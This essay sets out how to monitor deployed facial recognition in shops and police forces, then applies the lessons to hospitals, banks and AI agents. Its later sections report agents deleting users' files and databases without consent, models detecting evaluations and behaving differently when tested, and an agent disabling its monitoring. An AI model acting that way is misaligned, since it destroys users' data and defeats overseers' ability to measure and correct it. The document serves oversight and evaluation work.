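Facewatch's ordinary alerts take nine seconds on average to reach a shop, including those that its analysts examine. If police alerts take four seconds, either the company starts timing after the analyst has finished, or officers may receive matches that nobody has checked. Two employees in the shop could not compare the pictures in four seconds.

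Mistakes also become more serious when alerts go to the police, because an officer can arrest someone. Facewatch sends about 1,640 alerts a day. Suppose one in 100 went to the police and 2% of those alerts were about an innocent person, through either a false alert or a wrongful watchlist entry. Officers would then be sent after an innocent shopper about every three days.

Facewatch should therefore treat this as a new system and test it in one police area first, recording how quickly officers arrive, whom they stop and what they find. Foodstuffs North Island, by contrast, says it gives watchlist information to the police only when the law compels it to.

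### Rite Aid's eight years without measurement

In a court complaint filed in December 2023, the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from 2012 to 2020 without finding out how often it was wrong. Rite Aid settled, so no court tested the allegations. The company called the system a pilot in "a limited number of stores" and said it had ended the pilot more than three years earlier (VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*).

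The pilot was large, probably covering between 130 and 280 stores. The FTC's complaint (2023) describes one watchlist entry that set off more than 900 alerts in five days in over 130 stores, a majority of those with the technology.

Rite Aid first used facial recognition in a few stores but did not measure false alerts there. An internal presentation then argued for expansion and named only one risk, "[m]edia attention and customer acceptance". In its contract, the supplier disclaimed all responsibility for misidentifications. When Rite Aid changed suppliers, it again did not ask for test results.

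Rite Aid trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible". They enrolled at least tens of thousands of people, and the company generally kept the pictures indefinitely. It had sensible written standards for the pictures, such as even lighting and no glasses, but an employee told the supplier that most of the pictures from its facial recognition cameras didn't meet them.

For most entries, the instruction was to approach the person and ask them to leave. Even when the instruction in an alert was only to observe the person or offer customer service, staff recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them.

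Rite Aid's second system let staff record whether a match was bad, and company policy required them to record a result for every alert. Between December 2019 and July 2020, staff left about two thirds of these results blank. They recorded thousands of false alerts, but the completed third can't be used to calculate a reliable error rate because staff may have chosen which alerts to record.

The alert log nevertheless contained strong evidence that did not depend on staff. Over the same months, more than 5,000 alerts came from stores over 100 miles from the one that made the entry. More than 2,000 implied an impossible or implausible journey in the time between alerts. Sorting the log by entry would have shown in minutes that one entry made in the Bronx produced over 1,000 alerts in at most eleven weeks, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles.

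The effects also differed by neighbourhood. About 80% of Rite Aid's stores were in areas where white people were the largest group, but about 60% of the stores with facial recognition were in other areas. Stores in those other areas were therefore about six times as likely to have it as the rest.

Alerts in mainly Black and Asian areas were also significantly more likely to have low match scores, and low-scoring alerts were more often false. In announcing the settlement, the FTC said simply that the system was more likely to produce false alerts in those areas. That is a reasonable inference, but it relies on match scores because staff had mostly not recorded the results of alerts. In one case, staff called the police on a Black woman after the system matched her to a picture that the staff described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair".

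The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. If the company wants to use such systems for certain purposes later, it must first set up a monitoring programme, according to Inside Privacy's *Rite Aid settles FTC allegations regarding use of facial recognition technology*. The proposed order, as the FTC summarises it, adds several duties for any automated biometric security system:

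- stop using the system if the company cannot control the risks to customers;
- tell people when it puts them on a list, and when staff act against them because of an alert;
- investigate complaints and answer them in writing;
- delete biometric data within five years.

Rite Aid's chief executive must also certify every year that the company is complying with the order. Most entries in Rite Aid's old watchlist had no name, so the company could not have used it to meet the duty to notify people. The order now has little practical effect, since Rite Aid went bankrupt a second time and closed its last stores in October 2025, but other retailers could still use it as a checklist.

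### What Foodstuffs has promised, and what is still missing

In its August 2026 privacy assessment, Foodstuffs North Island commits to much of what Rite Aid neglected, including reviewing watchlists quarterly, keeping alert records for three years and following a set process after a misidentification. If a review finds a faulty entry, staff must delete it immediately and take further training.

The company also says it will regularly review whether the settings are right, whether the system still reduces serious harm and whether it is still necessary. It intends to update the assessment every year, or sooner if it changes how it uses the system.

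A quarter is a long time to leave a bad entry active, given that Rite Aid's Bronx entry produced its 1,000 alerts in less than that. A Foodstuffs entry works in only one store, so its false alerts could not spread as far, but a daily shopper there who resembles the person in the picture could have many unpleasant visits before the review.

New Zealand's Biometric Processing Privacy Code now requires some of this by law. It took effect in November 2025 and gave organisations already using biometrics until 3 August 2026 to comply, which probably explains the date of the assessment. Outside a trial, an organisation needs reasonable grounds to believe that the processing is effective, that no less intrusive alternative would do, and that the privacy risk is proportionate to the benefit. The table compares the company's commitments with the code and with what the Privacy Commissioner asked for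 before permanent use.

| Requirement or recommendation | Foodstuffs North Island's position in August 2026 | Not in the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioner: a match threshold of 92.5% | 93% | How many more listed people the system now misses |
| Commissioner: written procedures that match practice | Written procedures and staff training | How often staff skip the two-person check |
| Commissioner: monitoring by skin tone, including how stores respond | Bias is one item in the quarterly review | A method or any results |
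| Code: the system is effective | An independent estimate of 13% less serious harm | A range of uncertainty, or counts by type of incident |
| Code: the privacy risk is proportionate | The company's own judgement that it is | Alerts and misidentifications since the trial |

The last gap, the number of wrong approaches since the trial ended, is the hardest to excuse because Foodstuffs has published the system's benefits for the same period. The company says the system had prevented about 369 serious incidents by July 2026. If wrong approaches had continued at the trial's rate, there would have been about 28 more in the 22 months after it ended, though the higher threshold may have reduced that number. Foodstuffs records performance data and has a process for handling misidentifications, so it could presumably publish the actual number.

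### What the British police audits can and cannot show

Britain's ICO has gone further than most regulators in checking systems already in use, though its recent audits concern the police. It started with South Wales and Gwent, and ICO (2025) warned that the result did not amount to approval for every force. Winson's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that by August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. In November, the ICO published an audit of London's Metropolitan Police with 29 more recommendations.

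The ICO found that police forces complied better when using live facial recognition than when searching stored pictures. However, *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes the ICO's deputy commissioner, Emily Keaney, as saying that "significant improvements are still needed". The weak areas included senior oversight, training, record keeping, and checks on accuracy and bias.

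An audit of this kind mostly examines procedures. Auditors may find that operators are untrained, that a force keeps pictures for too long or that no senior officer is responsible, and each of these makes harm more likely. They also need to review individual alerts to find out how many innocent people officers have stopped. The number of recommendations does not measure that harm either, because one may concern a missing policy document and another a missing accuracy test.

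The ICO audited Essex Police in November 2025, with the force's consent, and concluded that its data protection for live facial recognition gave a "reasonable" level of assurance (ICO's *Essex Police* (2026)). Yet the Cambridge researchers had already found that the same system missed about half of watchlisted people and was biased in whom it recognised. The two findings are compatible. The ICO noted that the force had identified the accuracy and bias risks and referred them to its senior board, as a good procedure should ensure, but the board could discuss them only because someone had tested the system.

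Police inspectors came closer to identifying harm by looking at how investigators used searches of stored pictures. According to Bot Mutiny, some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead and needed further enquiries, and in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on matches and took inappropriate action. An auditor who read only the policy could have found the correct rule there and missed these problems.

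Shops may eventually face similar scrutiny. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) promises an oversight body with power to enforce standards for the police and other public bodies. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, welcomes the promise of a separate code for businesses and asks how it will be enforced.

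### A monitoring plan for a shop

A shop that records the counts and alert histories described in earlier sections has most of the data it needs. It should also log the date of every new camera, software version, threshold, watchlist rule and permitted use. Otherwise nobody can tell what caused a sudden fall in alerts.

| When | What to check | What to do about a problem |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | Every known misidentification | Switch off the entry, save the footage and contact the person |
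| Every week | Entries with several rejected alerts, and alerts with no recorded result | Switch off the entry until two people have reviewed it; complete the records |
| Every quarter | A random sample of entries against the original footage, results of planted alerts, error rates by skin tone | Trace the affected customers, retrain or replace checkers, and pause if the rule below requires it |
| Before any change | Saved test video, replayed with the new software or settings | Keep the old version |
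| Every year | A new seeded test, and incidents compared with stores that do not have the system | Remove the system from stores that can no longer justify it |

The weekly check takes very little work, because at the alert rate of the New Zealand trial, a store would have two or three alerts a week to review. A company with a shared watchlist should also search automatically for alerts that place the same person at two stores too far apart to travel between in the time.

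The yearly comparison requires some stores without the system, and a chain that installs it everywhere will have none. The chain can leave a few stores without it, or switch it off in randomly chosen stores for a few months each. A manager may reasonably refuse to go without the system in a dangerous store, so the chain should choose from the quieter ones, where the case for the system is weakest.

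Store managers need to see their own stores' results every week. Staff safety representatives should see them too, since employees suffer both from violence in stores and from confrontations caused by false alerts. The person who can suspend the system should not have a bonus that depends on reducing theft. An outside evaluator should have the complete log.

Operators should publish their counts every quarter, including those from days with no alerts. A British police log, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, lists three days at the port of Holyhead when cameras scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 and produced no alerts. Leaving out such days would make the system look more productive than it is.

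A headline figure is not enough to evaluate a system. According to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*, the Metropolitan Police announced "just one false alert" among almost half a million faces in a Croydon pilot, but did not release the full evaluation at the same time. The force said its annual report, due around October 2026, would include information on the project.

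Sharing data more widely than this creates further risks. In October 2026 the ICO reprimanded the Metropolitan Police over privacy failings linked to Auror, the crime-reporting platform that Foodstuffs stores also use (Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*). An evaluator or regulator rarely needs names or faces, so the shop should remove them before sharing the data.

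Shoppers can report errors only if they know an alert was involved. When an alert leads staff to approach someone, they should hand over a card with the store, the time, an alert number and a telephone number that a person answers. The alert number would let the shop find its record without asking an innocent customer for a passport. Once someone complains, the shop should keep any footage of the visit, which might otherwise be deleted within a few weeks. It should reply within days and say whether the fault lay in the watchlist entry, the match or the approach by staff. An independent person should review any refusal to correct an entry.

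### When to suspend the system

A shop should decide in advance what result would make it stop, because after a bad quarter it can always find a reason to wait for one more. Suppose a chain of 25 stores uses the New Zealand trial as its baseline. The trial had nine known wrong approaches in seven months, an average of 3.9 per quarter. If mistakes happen independently, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of any given number in a quarter.

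| Pause after this many wrong approaches in a quarter | Chance of a pause if nothing has changed | Chance of a pause if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 19% | 78% |
| 8 or more | 4% | 51% |
| 10 or more | 0.6% | 25% |

Pausing at eight wrong approaches is a fair compromise. The chain would pause needlessly about once in six years, and if the error rate doubled, it would have a 94% chance of noticing within a year. A larger chain needs a higher threshold, though not in proportion to its size. With 50 stores, a threshold of 13 would give a similar risk of a needless pause.

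Two wrong approaches at one store in a quarter should prompt a review but not an automatic pause, because chance alone would produce about one such store a year across the chain.

The first step in a pause should be for staff to stop asking people to leave on the basis of an alert alone. They can still watch the person and respond to threatening behaviour, as they would in any store. Switching the system off immediately seems worse. The latest estimate for the trial, about 115 serious events prevented, implies that the system prevents nearly four a week across the 25 stores. Switching it off for a fortnight could therefore allow seven or eight, while sparing only about one person a wrong approach even if the rate had doubled. If the chain cannot find and fix the cause within two weeks, it should switch the system off.

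The rule counts only recorded mistakes, so careless records would make the system look safer than it is. The chain therefore needs a second limit, such as no more than 5% of alerts lacking a clear result. The New Zealand trial would have slightly exceeded that limit, with 6% of its notes unclear, and Rite Aid would have far exceeded it, with two thirds blank.

Some failures should lead to immediate suspension, whatever the counts. They include a failure to delete shoppers' faces on time, widespread skipping of the two-person check, and a test that shows a serious difference between ethnic groups. The New Zealand Commissioner accepted the intrusion only because of such safeguards, so a store without them is running a different system from the one he approved.

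Essex Police commissioned two academic studies of their facial recognition system, and only one suggested bias in whom it recognised. The force suspended the system without waiting for the experts to agree. Before deciding to resume, it reviewed the results with the software's supplier, sought an update, changed its procedures and asked for another academic assessment. A shop's rule for suspending its system should set similar conditions for restarting and name the person who decides whether the shop has met them.

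## What carries over to other AI systems in use

The shop cases support five practices: publishing the totals behind an error rate, planting cases with known answers, evaluating staff and software together, keeping a comparison group, and deciding in advance what would make the operator stop. Hospitals, banks and software companies face many of the same problems when they use AI.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports what practitioners told the US standards institute NIST about those problems. NIST staff held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and people from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. Much of what they heard would be familiar to anyone who has tried to evaluate a supermarket's facial recognition cameras. Attendees lacked reliable answers to check a system's output against,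 asked whether anyone had established a baseline, and did not know what the plan was when monitoring found something odd. Because the report collects expert views, it is good evidence that these problems exist but cannot show how common each one is.

### Is face recognition too narrow a case?

A sceptic could reply that facial recognition is a poor guide to other AI systems. It does one job, and each match is either right or wrong. A chatbot may do tasks as different as drafting a contract and booking a flight, and many of its answers are neither right nor wrong. Its supplier may replace the underlying model next month. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested, which facial recognition systems don't do.

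Monitoring depends on the particular use, which Rao and colleagues list as a barrier in its own right. They cite a warning that patterns found with Clio, a tool Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, may not hold for other AI systems.

At Essex Police, a match threshold did not carry over even from one face recognition product to another, so a shop's error rates and pause limits are unlikely to suit a hospital. Methods should carry over better, because they depend on features that many systems share, such as rare errors, people who act on the output, and results that would have varied even without the system. A fraud detector has all of these, as well as a score and a threshold. The hardest case is an agent, a chatbot that acts for its user by sending email, editing files or buying things.

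| Practice | Medical triage tool | Fraud detector | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the total | Urgent patients seen | Genuine payments processed | Tasks in which it could change or delete something |
| Plant known cases | Old cases with known outcomes | Payments staged by the bank | Copies of real tasks with a trap added |
| Include the people | Nurses who can overrule it | Staff who review blocked payments | The user who grants permissions |
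| Keep a comparison | Clinics still waiting for the tool | A few flagged payments let through at random | Users still on the previous version |
| Decide when to stop | Go back to the nurses' own ranking | Send every alert to a person | Withdraw the permission to delete |

### Incident counts need a number of uses

OpenAI has published reports of its own agents misbehaving. It released the first six under a new disclosure framework in September 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By 26 September it had also warned more than 100 organisations about "misaligned agent activity" linked to its models (TechSpot, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings*). In October it disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses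 four more rogue AI incidents*).

None of these figures is an error rate. If the 100 warnings meant that 100 tasks went wrong, the error rate would be one in 10,000 for a million tasks, or one in ten million for a billion. A hospital might accept only the lower rate, so it needs the number of tasks from the same period as well as the number of incidents.

What the company counts as a use also matters. Suppose 20,000 people give an agent a million tasks, the agent takes 200 actions in each, and 50 tasks end with it destroying a different user's data.

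| Invented example: 50 incidents | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per action | 200 million | 1 in 4 million |
| Per task | 1 million | 1 in 20,000 |
| Per task in which the agent could delete data | 100,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Per user | 20,000 | 1 in 400 |

The rate per action has the same weakness as a shop's rate per scan, since an agent that takes more steps to do the same work will look safer. The third row is the relevant one for someone deciding whether to give an agent access to a database, because it leaves out tasks that could not have ended in a deletion, just as an alert that staff ignored could not have led them to approach the wrong person.

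Late discovery also makes recent incident counts hard to interpret. OpenAI took months to discover and disclose two of the incidents it reported in October, both of which it classed as critical (Forlini). A low count for the latest quarter may therefore mean that a company's agents have improved, or that nobody has found the most recent incidents yet. If only half of all incidents come to light within three months, a count of 20 for the latest quarter suggests that about 40 happened. A company can help readers account for this delay by publishing when each incident happened and when somebody noticed it.

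Better detection also raises the number of recorded incidents. OpenAI introduced a new internal process for reporting safety issues when it made its first six disclosures (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). If the process works, the company should record more incidents next year even if its agents behave the same way. A rival that looks less carefully will seem safer, so each company should also publish what share of its agents' work it reviewed.

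Public databases don't solve this. One workshop attendee told NIST that current incident monitoring depends heavily on news coverage, and the databases use different criteria for what to include. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that the transparency laws passed so far in the United States would not cover events like OpenAI's.

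The sceptic's objection does little to weaken the case for this first practice. A total is harder to choose for an agent with many purposes, but it is also more necessary, because a single average could hide a dangerous use among millions of harmless ones.

### Planted cases when the answer is known

A bank never learns about some of the frauds it misses, and often learns about others only weeks later, when a customer complains. Papers reviewed by Rao and colleagues describe correct answers after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". Missed matches in facial recognition pose a similar problem, and planted cases help with both. The bank can stage 300 fraudulent payments between accounts it controls and count how many the detector stops. If it stops 240, the detection rate is 80%, with a 95% range from about 75% to 84%. The test will probably overstate the detector's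 performance, since staff can imitate only the frauds they know about, just as a facial recognition test overstates a camera's performance when volunteers don't pull their caps down.

Planted cases can also test the people who do the monitoring. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams had to find a hidden objective in a language model. Success depended heavily on having samples of the model's training data, and the team without them failed. The exercise did not test a system in ordinary use, but it implies that an outside auditor with little access provides little reassurance by finding nothing wrong. The best way to judge how much reassurance the auditor provides is by their record of finding planted faults.

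### When there is no single right answer

Many chatbot outputs can't be tested so cleanly. Two good summaries of a patient's history can differ in nearly every sentence, and two doctors may disagree about which is better. The sceptic has a point here, but facial recognition results in shops can also be hard to check. A face match is either right or wrong, but the New Zealand trial's records often did not show which. It can be even harder to establish whether a person on the watchlist stole something.

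An evaluator can make some progress by asking narrower questions, such as whether a summary left out an allergy or whether an agent sent money to the right account. These questions have correct answers even if there is none for the overall quality of the work. The evaluator can also insert one serious mistake into a sound summary and see whether the reviewers catch it.

For the rest, the evaluator needs human judgement, preferably from two people who decide separately. Some operators use a second language model as the judge because it is cheaper, and attendees at the NIST workshops asked how this should fit with human review. That should depend on whether the two models make the same mistakes. A judge trained on similar data may accept a plausible error for the same reason the first model made it, much as a second shop employee tends to accept the lookalike who fooled the first. So human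 reviewers should check a random sample of the answers the judge passed as well as those it rejected.

### Models that detect a test

Planted cases are least reliable when a model can tell them from real work. Rao and colleagues report that developers have found that some models can detect an evaluation, which raises the suspicion that these models behave differently in ordinary use. The researchers they cite also worry that a model could pursue other goals when it is unlikely to be caught and cooperate the rest of the time.

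A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of real tasks but never when it detects a test, and it detects a fraction *s* of the planted ones. The test will then measure

*r* × (1 − *s*).

If the model misbehaves in one real task in 1,000, but detects 90% of planted tests and behaves well in those, the evaluator will on average measure a misbehaviour rate of one in 10,000. With 3,000 planted tests, the evaluator has about a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour. If the model detected none of the tests, that chance would be 5%.

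Permanent tests that are hard to recognise, like planted alerts for shop staff, should help with language models too. An evaluator can copy real user tasks, remove the personal details and change one thing, such as adding a password that the model could misuse. Before relying on the results, the evaluator should check whether the model can tell the altered tasks from untouched ones. If it can, a clean result is much weaker evidence of how the model behaves in normal use.

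Evaluators can also read the model's written reasoning, where it may mention that it suspects a test. But this check is getting weaker. According to Fortune, OpenAI's evaluations of its model Astra found a substantial decline in how much that reasoning can reveal about potential misbehaviour. Evaluators therefore also need records of which tools agents called in real use, which files they changed and which permissions they had at the time. These records can show that an agent deleted a file even if its written reasoning is misleading.

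A test with planted cases can show nearly everything about how well a camera recognises people under the test's conditions. Such tests are less informative for the most capable AI agents, which may recognise a test and behave differently. A planted task can still reveal that an agent is unsafe, but passing it is weak evidence of safety unless the agent could not have recognised the test.

### Evaluating people and software together

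Suppose a triage tool misses 10 of every 100 urgent patients, and nurses working without it miss 15. If their mistakes were independent and either could move a patient up the queue, together they would miss only one or two in 100. If the nurses always deferred to the tool, they would miss 10. A laboratory test of the tool would give the same result in both cases, so only a study that includes the nurses can distinguish them.

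The NIST workshops suggest that researchers have neglected how people and AI interact. The topic came up more in the workshops than in the published papers, and attendees raised a wider range of problems about it than about any other kind of monitoring. One attendee asked how to record changes in users' behaviour as they get used to a system. A nurse who has seen a tool give good advice for six months may question it less than she did during the trial.

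An agent's user has more influence over the result than a nurse or a shop employee, because the user also decides what the agent can access. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) records that GPT-5.6 Sol deleted users' files and entire operational databases without consent. The entry, which a language model wrote from news coverage, attributes the harm to how the system interpreted its instructions and permissions. OpenAI had warned of risks beforehand.

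A test of the model alone would show whether it follows instructions. An evaluation of the model in use would also cover what access people grant when they are in a hurry, whether the warning leads any of them to grant less, and how many have a backup. If hardly anyone changes a setting after reading the warning, it gives users little protection, just as Facewatch's rule that shops must confirm their own reports did little to protect Byron Long.

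Asking users to approve every step is not a dependable safeguard either. One paper that Rao and colleagues reviewed notes that people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of an AI system. Someone who has approved 50 actions in a morning will probably approve the next one without checking it. The developer can measure this by occasionally asking users to approve a harmless but plainly wrong action, then cancelling it whatever they choose.

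This practice applies to AI agents at least as strongly as to cameras. The main difference is that a shop can train its staff and choose the best checkers, while a chatbot's developer can't train or choose its users.

### Comparison groups are easy to start and hard to keep clean

A software company can set up a comparison far more easily than a supermarket chain, by giving a new version to a random half of its users and counting serious complaints in both halves. Suppose each half has a million users, and about 1,000 in each complain. By the same kind of calculation as for the shop trials, the two counts would usually differ by no more than about 9% through chance alone. The New Zealand trial, with 25 stores, could not have been nearly that precise.

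But complaints may be a poor measure. Attendees told NIST that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys unless they are unhappy. Some harms do not show up in any one user's records. A chatbot that slightly misinforms thousands of people about an election may produce no complaints, and if those people repeat the error to others, it will reach the comparison group too.

People can also use AI that the evaluator doesn't know about. Employees with an approved tool may still ask a chatbot some questions through a personal account, and NIST's attendees called this a real obstacle to monitoring. Suppose a new tool would cut doctors' errors from 100 to 80, but half the doctors in the comparison clinics already use an equally good chatbot on their phones. Doctors in those clinics would make 90 errors instead of 100, so the evaluator would measure an 11% reduction, although the true reduction compared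 with no AI is 20%. Evaluators should at least survey the comparison group anonymously about what AI they use.

Frequent updates are the main difficulty in applying these trial methods to other AI systems. Foodstuffs North Island changed one setting during its trial, but a supplier of language models might release three versions in seven months. The results would then cover a mix of versions that is no longer for sale. A hospital running a trial can ask the supplier to keep the version fixed. If the supplier refuses, the hospital can record which version handled each case, and the supplier can keep a small random group on the old version for a few months after each release.

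The sceptic's point about changing models is therefore a reason to run comparisons continuously rather than go without them. The same changes would affect a before-and-after figure, and there would be nothing to compare them with.

### Stopping rules for a system that keeps growing

Participants in the NIST workshops wanted limits that would trigger a review or correction once a system strayed from its baseline. They also described pressure against such limits, including a habit of moving fast even where mistakes have serious consequences. That pressure is the reason to set the limit early, and the same reason applied to the shops.

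A simple count of incidents works for a chain with a steady number of stores, but an agent's use may triple in a few months. Suppose an agent normally causes four serious incidents per million tasks and handles a million tasks a month. If incidents are independent, a rule to pause the agent when it reaches nine incidents in a month would pause it needlessly in about 2% of months. At three million tasks a month, the same agent would average 12 incidents, and the rule would pause it in 84% of months even though it was no more dangerous per task. The limit would have to rise to 20 to keep needless pauses to about 2% of months.

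Adjusting for use in this way is statistically correct, but it lets total harm grow without limit as use increases. Twelve ruined databases a month are worse than four, whatever the rate. A company should therefore also limit the total, and should stop the system after a single occurrence of some events, such as an agent disabling the software that monitors it.

Stopping an agent can be more selective than stopping a camera. The developer can remove the agent's ability to delete files and leave everything else running, or go back to an earlier version whose record it already knows. It can't do either once it has published an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Attendees told Rao and colleagues that it is hard even to track what happens to such models after release. The developer has to apply its stopping rule to these models before releasing them.

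### What European law requires, and from when

Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems to monitor them after sale. They must write a monitoring plan for each system, keep it with the system's technical documentation, and use what they learn to check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. Where relevant, they must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems (European Commission).

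Sources disagree about when the monitoring duty in Article 72 of the AI Act starts. The Act originally set August 2026. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set their requirements, but did not change the date from which Article 72 applies. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems becomes applicable* therefore dates the duty from 2 August 2026.

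In practice the duty seems to start later, because until the postponed rules apply, no system is legally high-risk and the supplier has no requirements to check it against. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 2 December 2027 as the start of the obligations for high-risk uses listed in the Act, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, use the same dates for the related duty to report serious incidents. Suppliers should plan for these dates, but those that already have a system on the market would be wise to start collecting data now, because they will need a baseline.

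Many existing systems will remain exempt for longer. The amended Act covers a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the rules begin to apply, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 (European Union). A camera system could run unchanged for years and stay exempt. A product built on a language model is more likely to lose the exemption because its supplier will want to install newer models.

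The duty also leaves gaps. The European Commission cites chatbots as an example of systems with transparency obligations, such as telling people that they are dealing with AI. A general chatbot that manages someone's email would therefore not have to meet Article 72 unless its intended purpose made it high-risk. Suppliers also do not have to collect sensitive operational data from police forces, and this data could include the records that would reveal mistakes in police face recognition.

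The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to issue guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, three months before the first of the later dates. If the template requires only a description of procedures, suppliers could comply without learning how often their systems are wrong. It should also require the number of uses each error count covers, the results of planted cases, the comparison the supplier intends to keep, and the result that would lead the supplier to withdraw the system.
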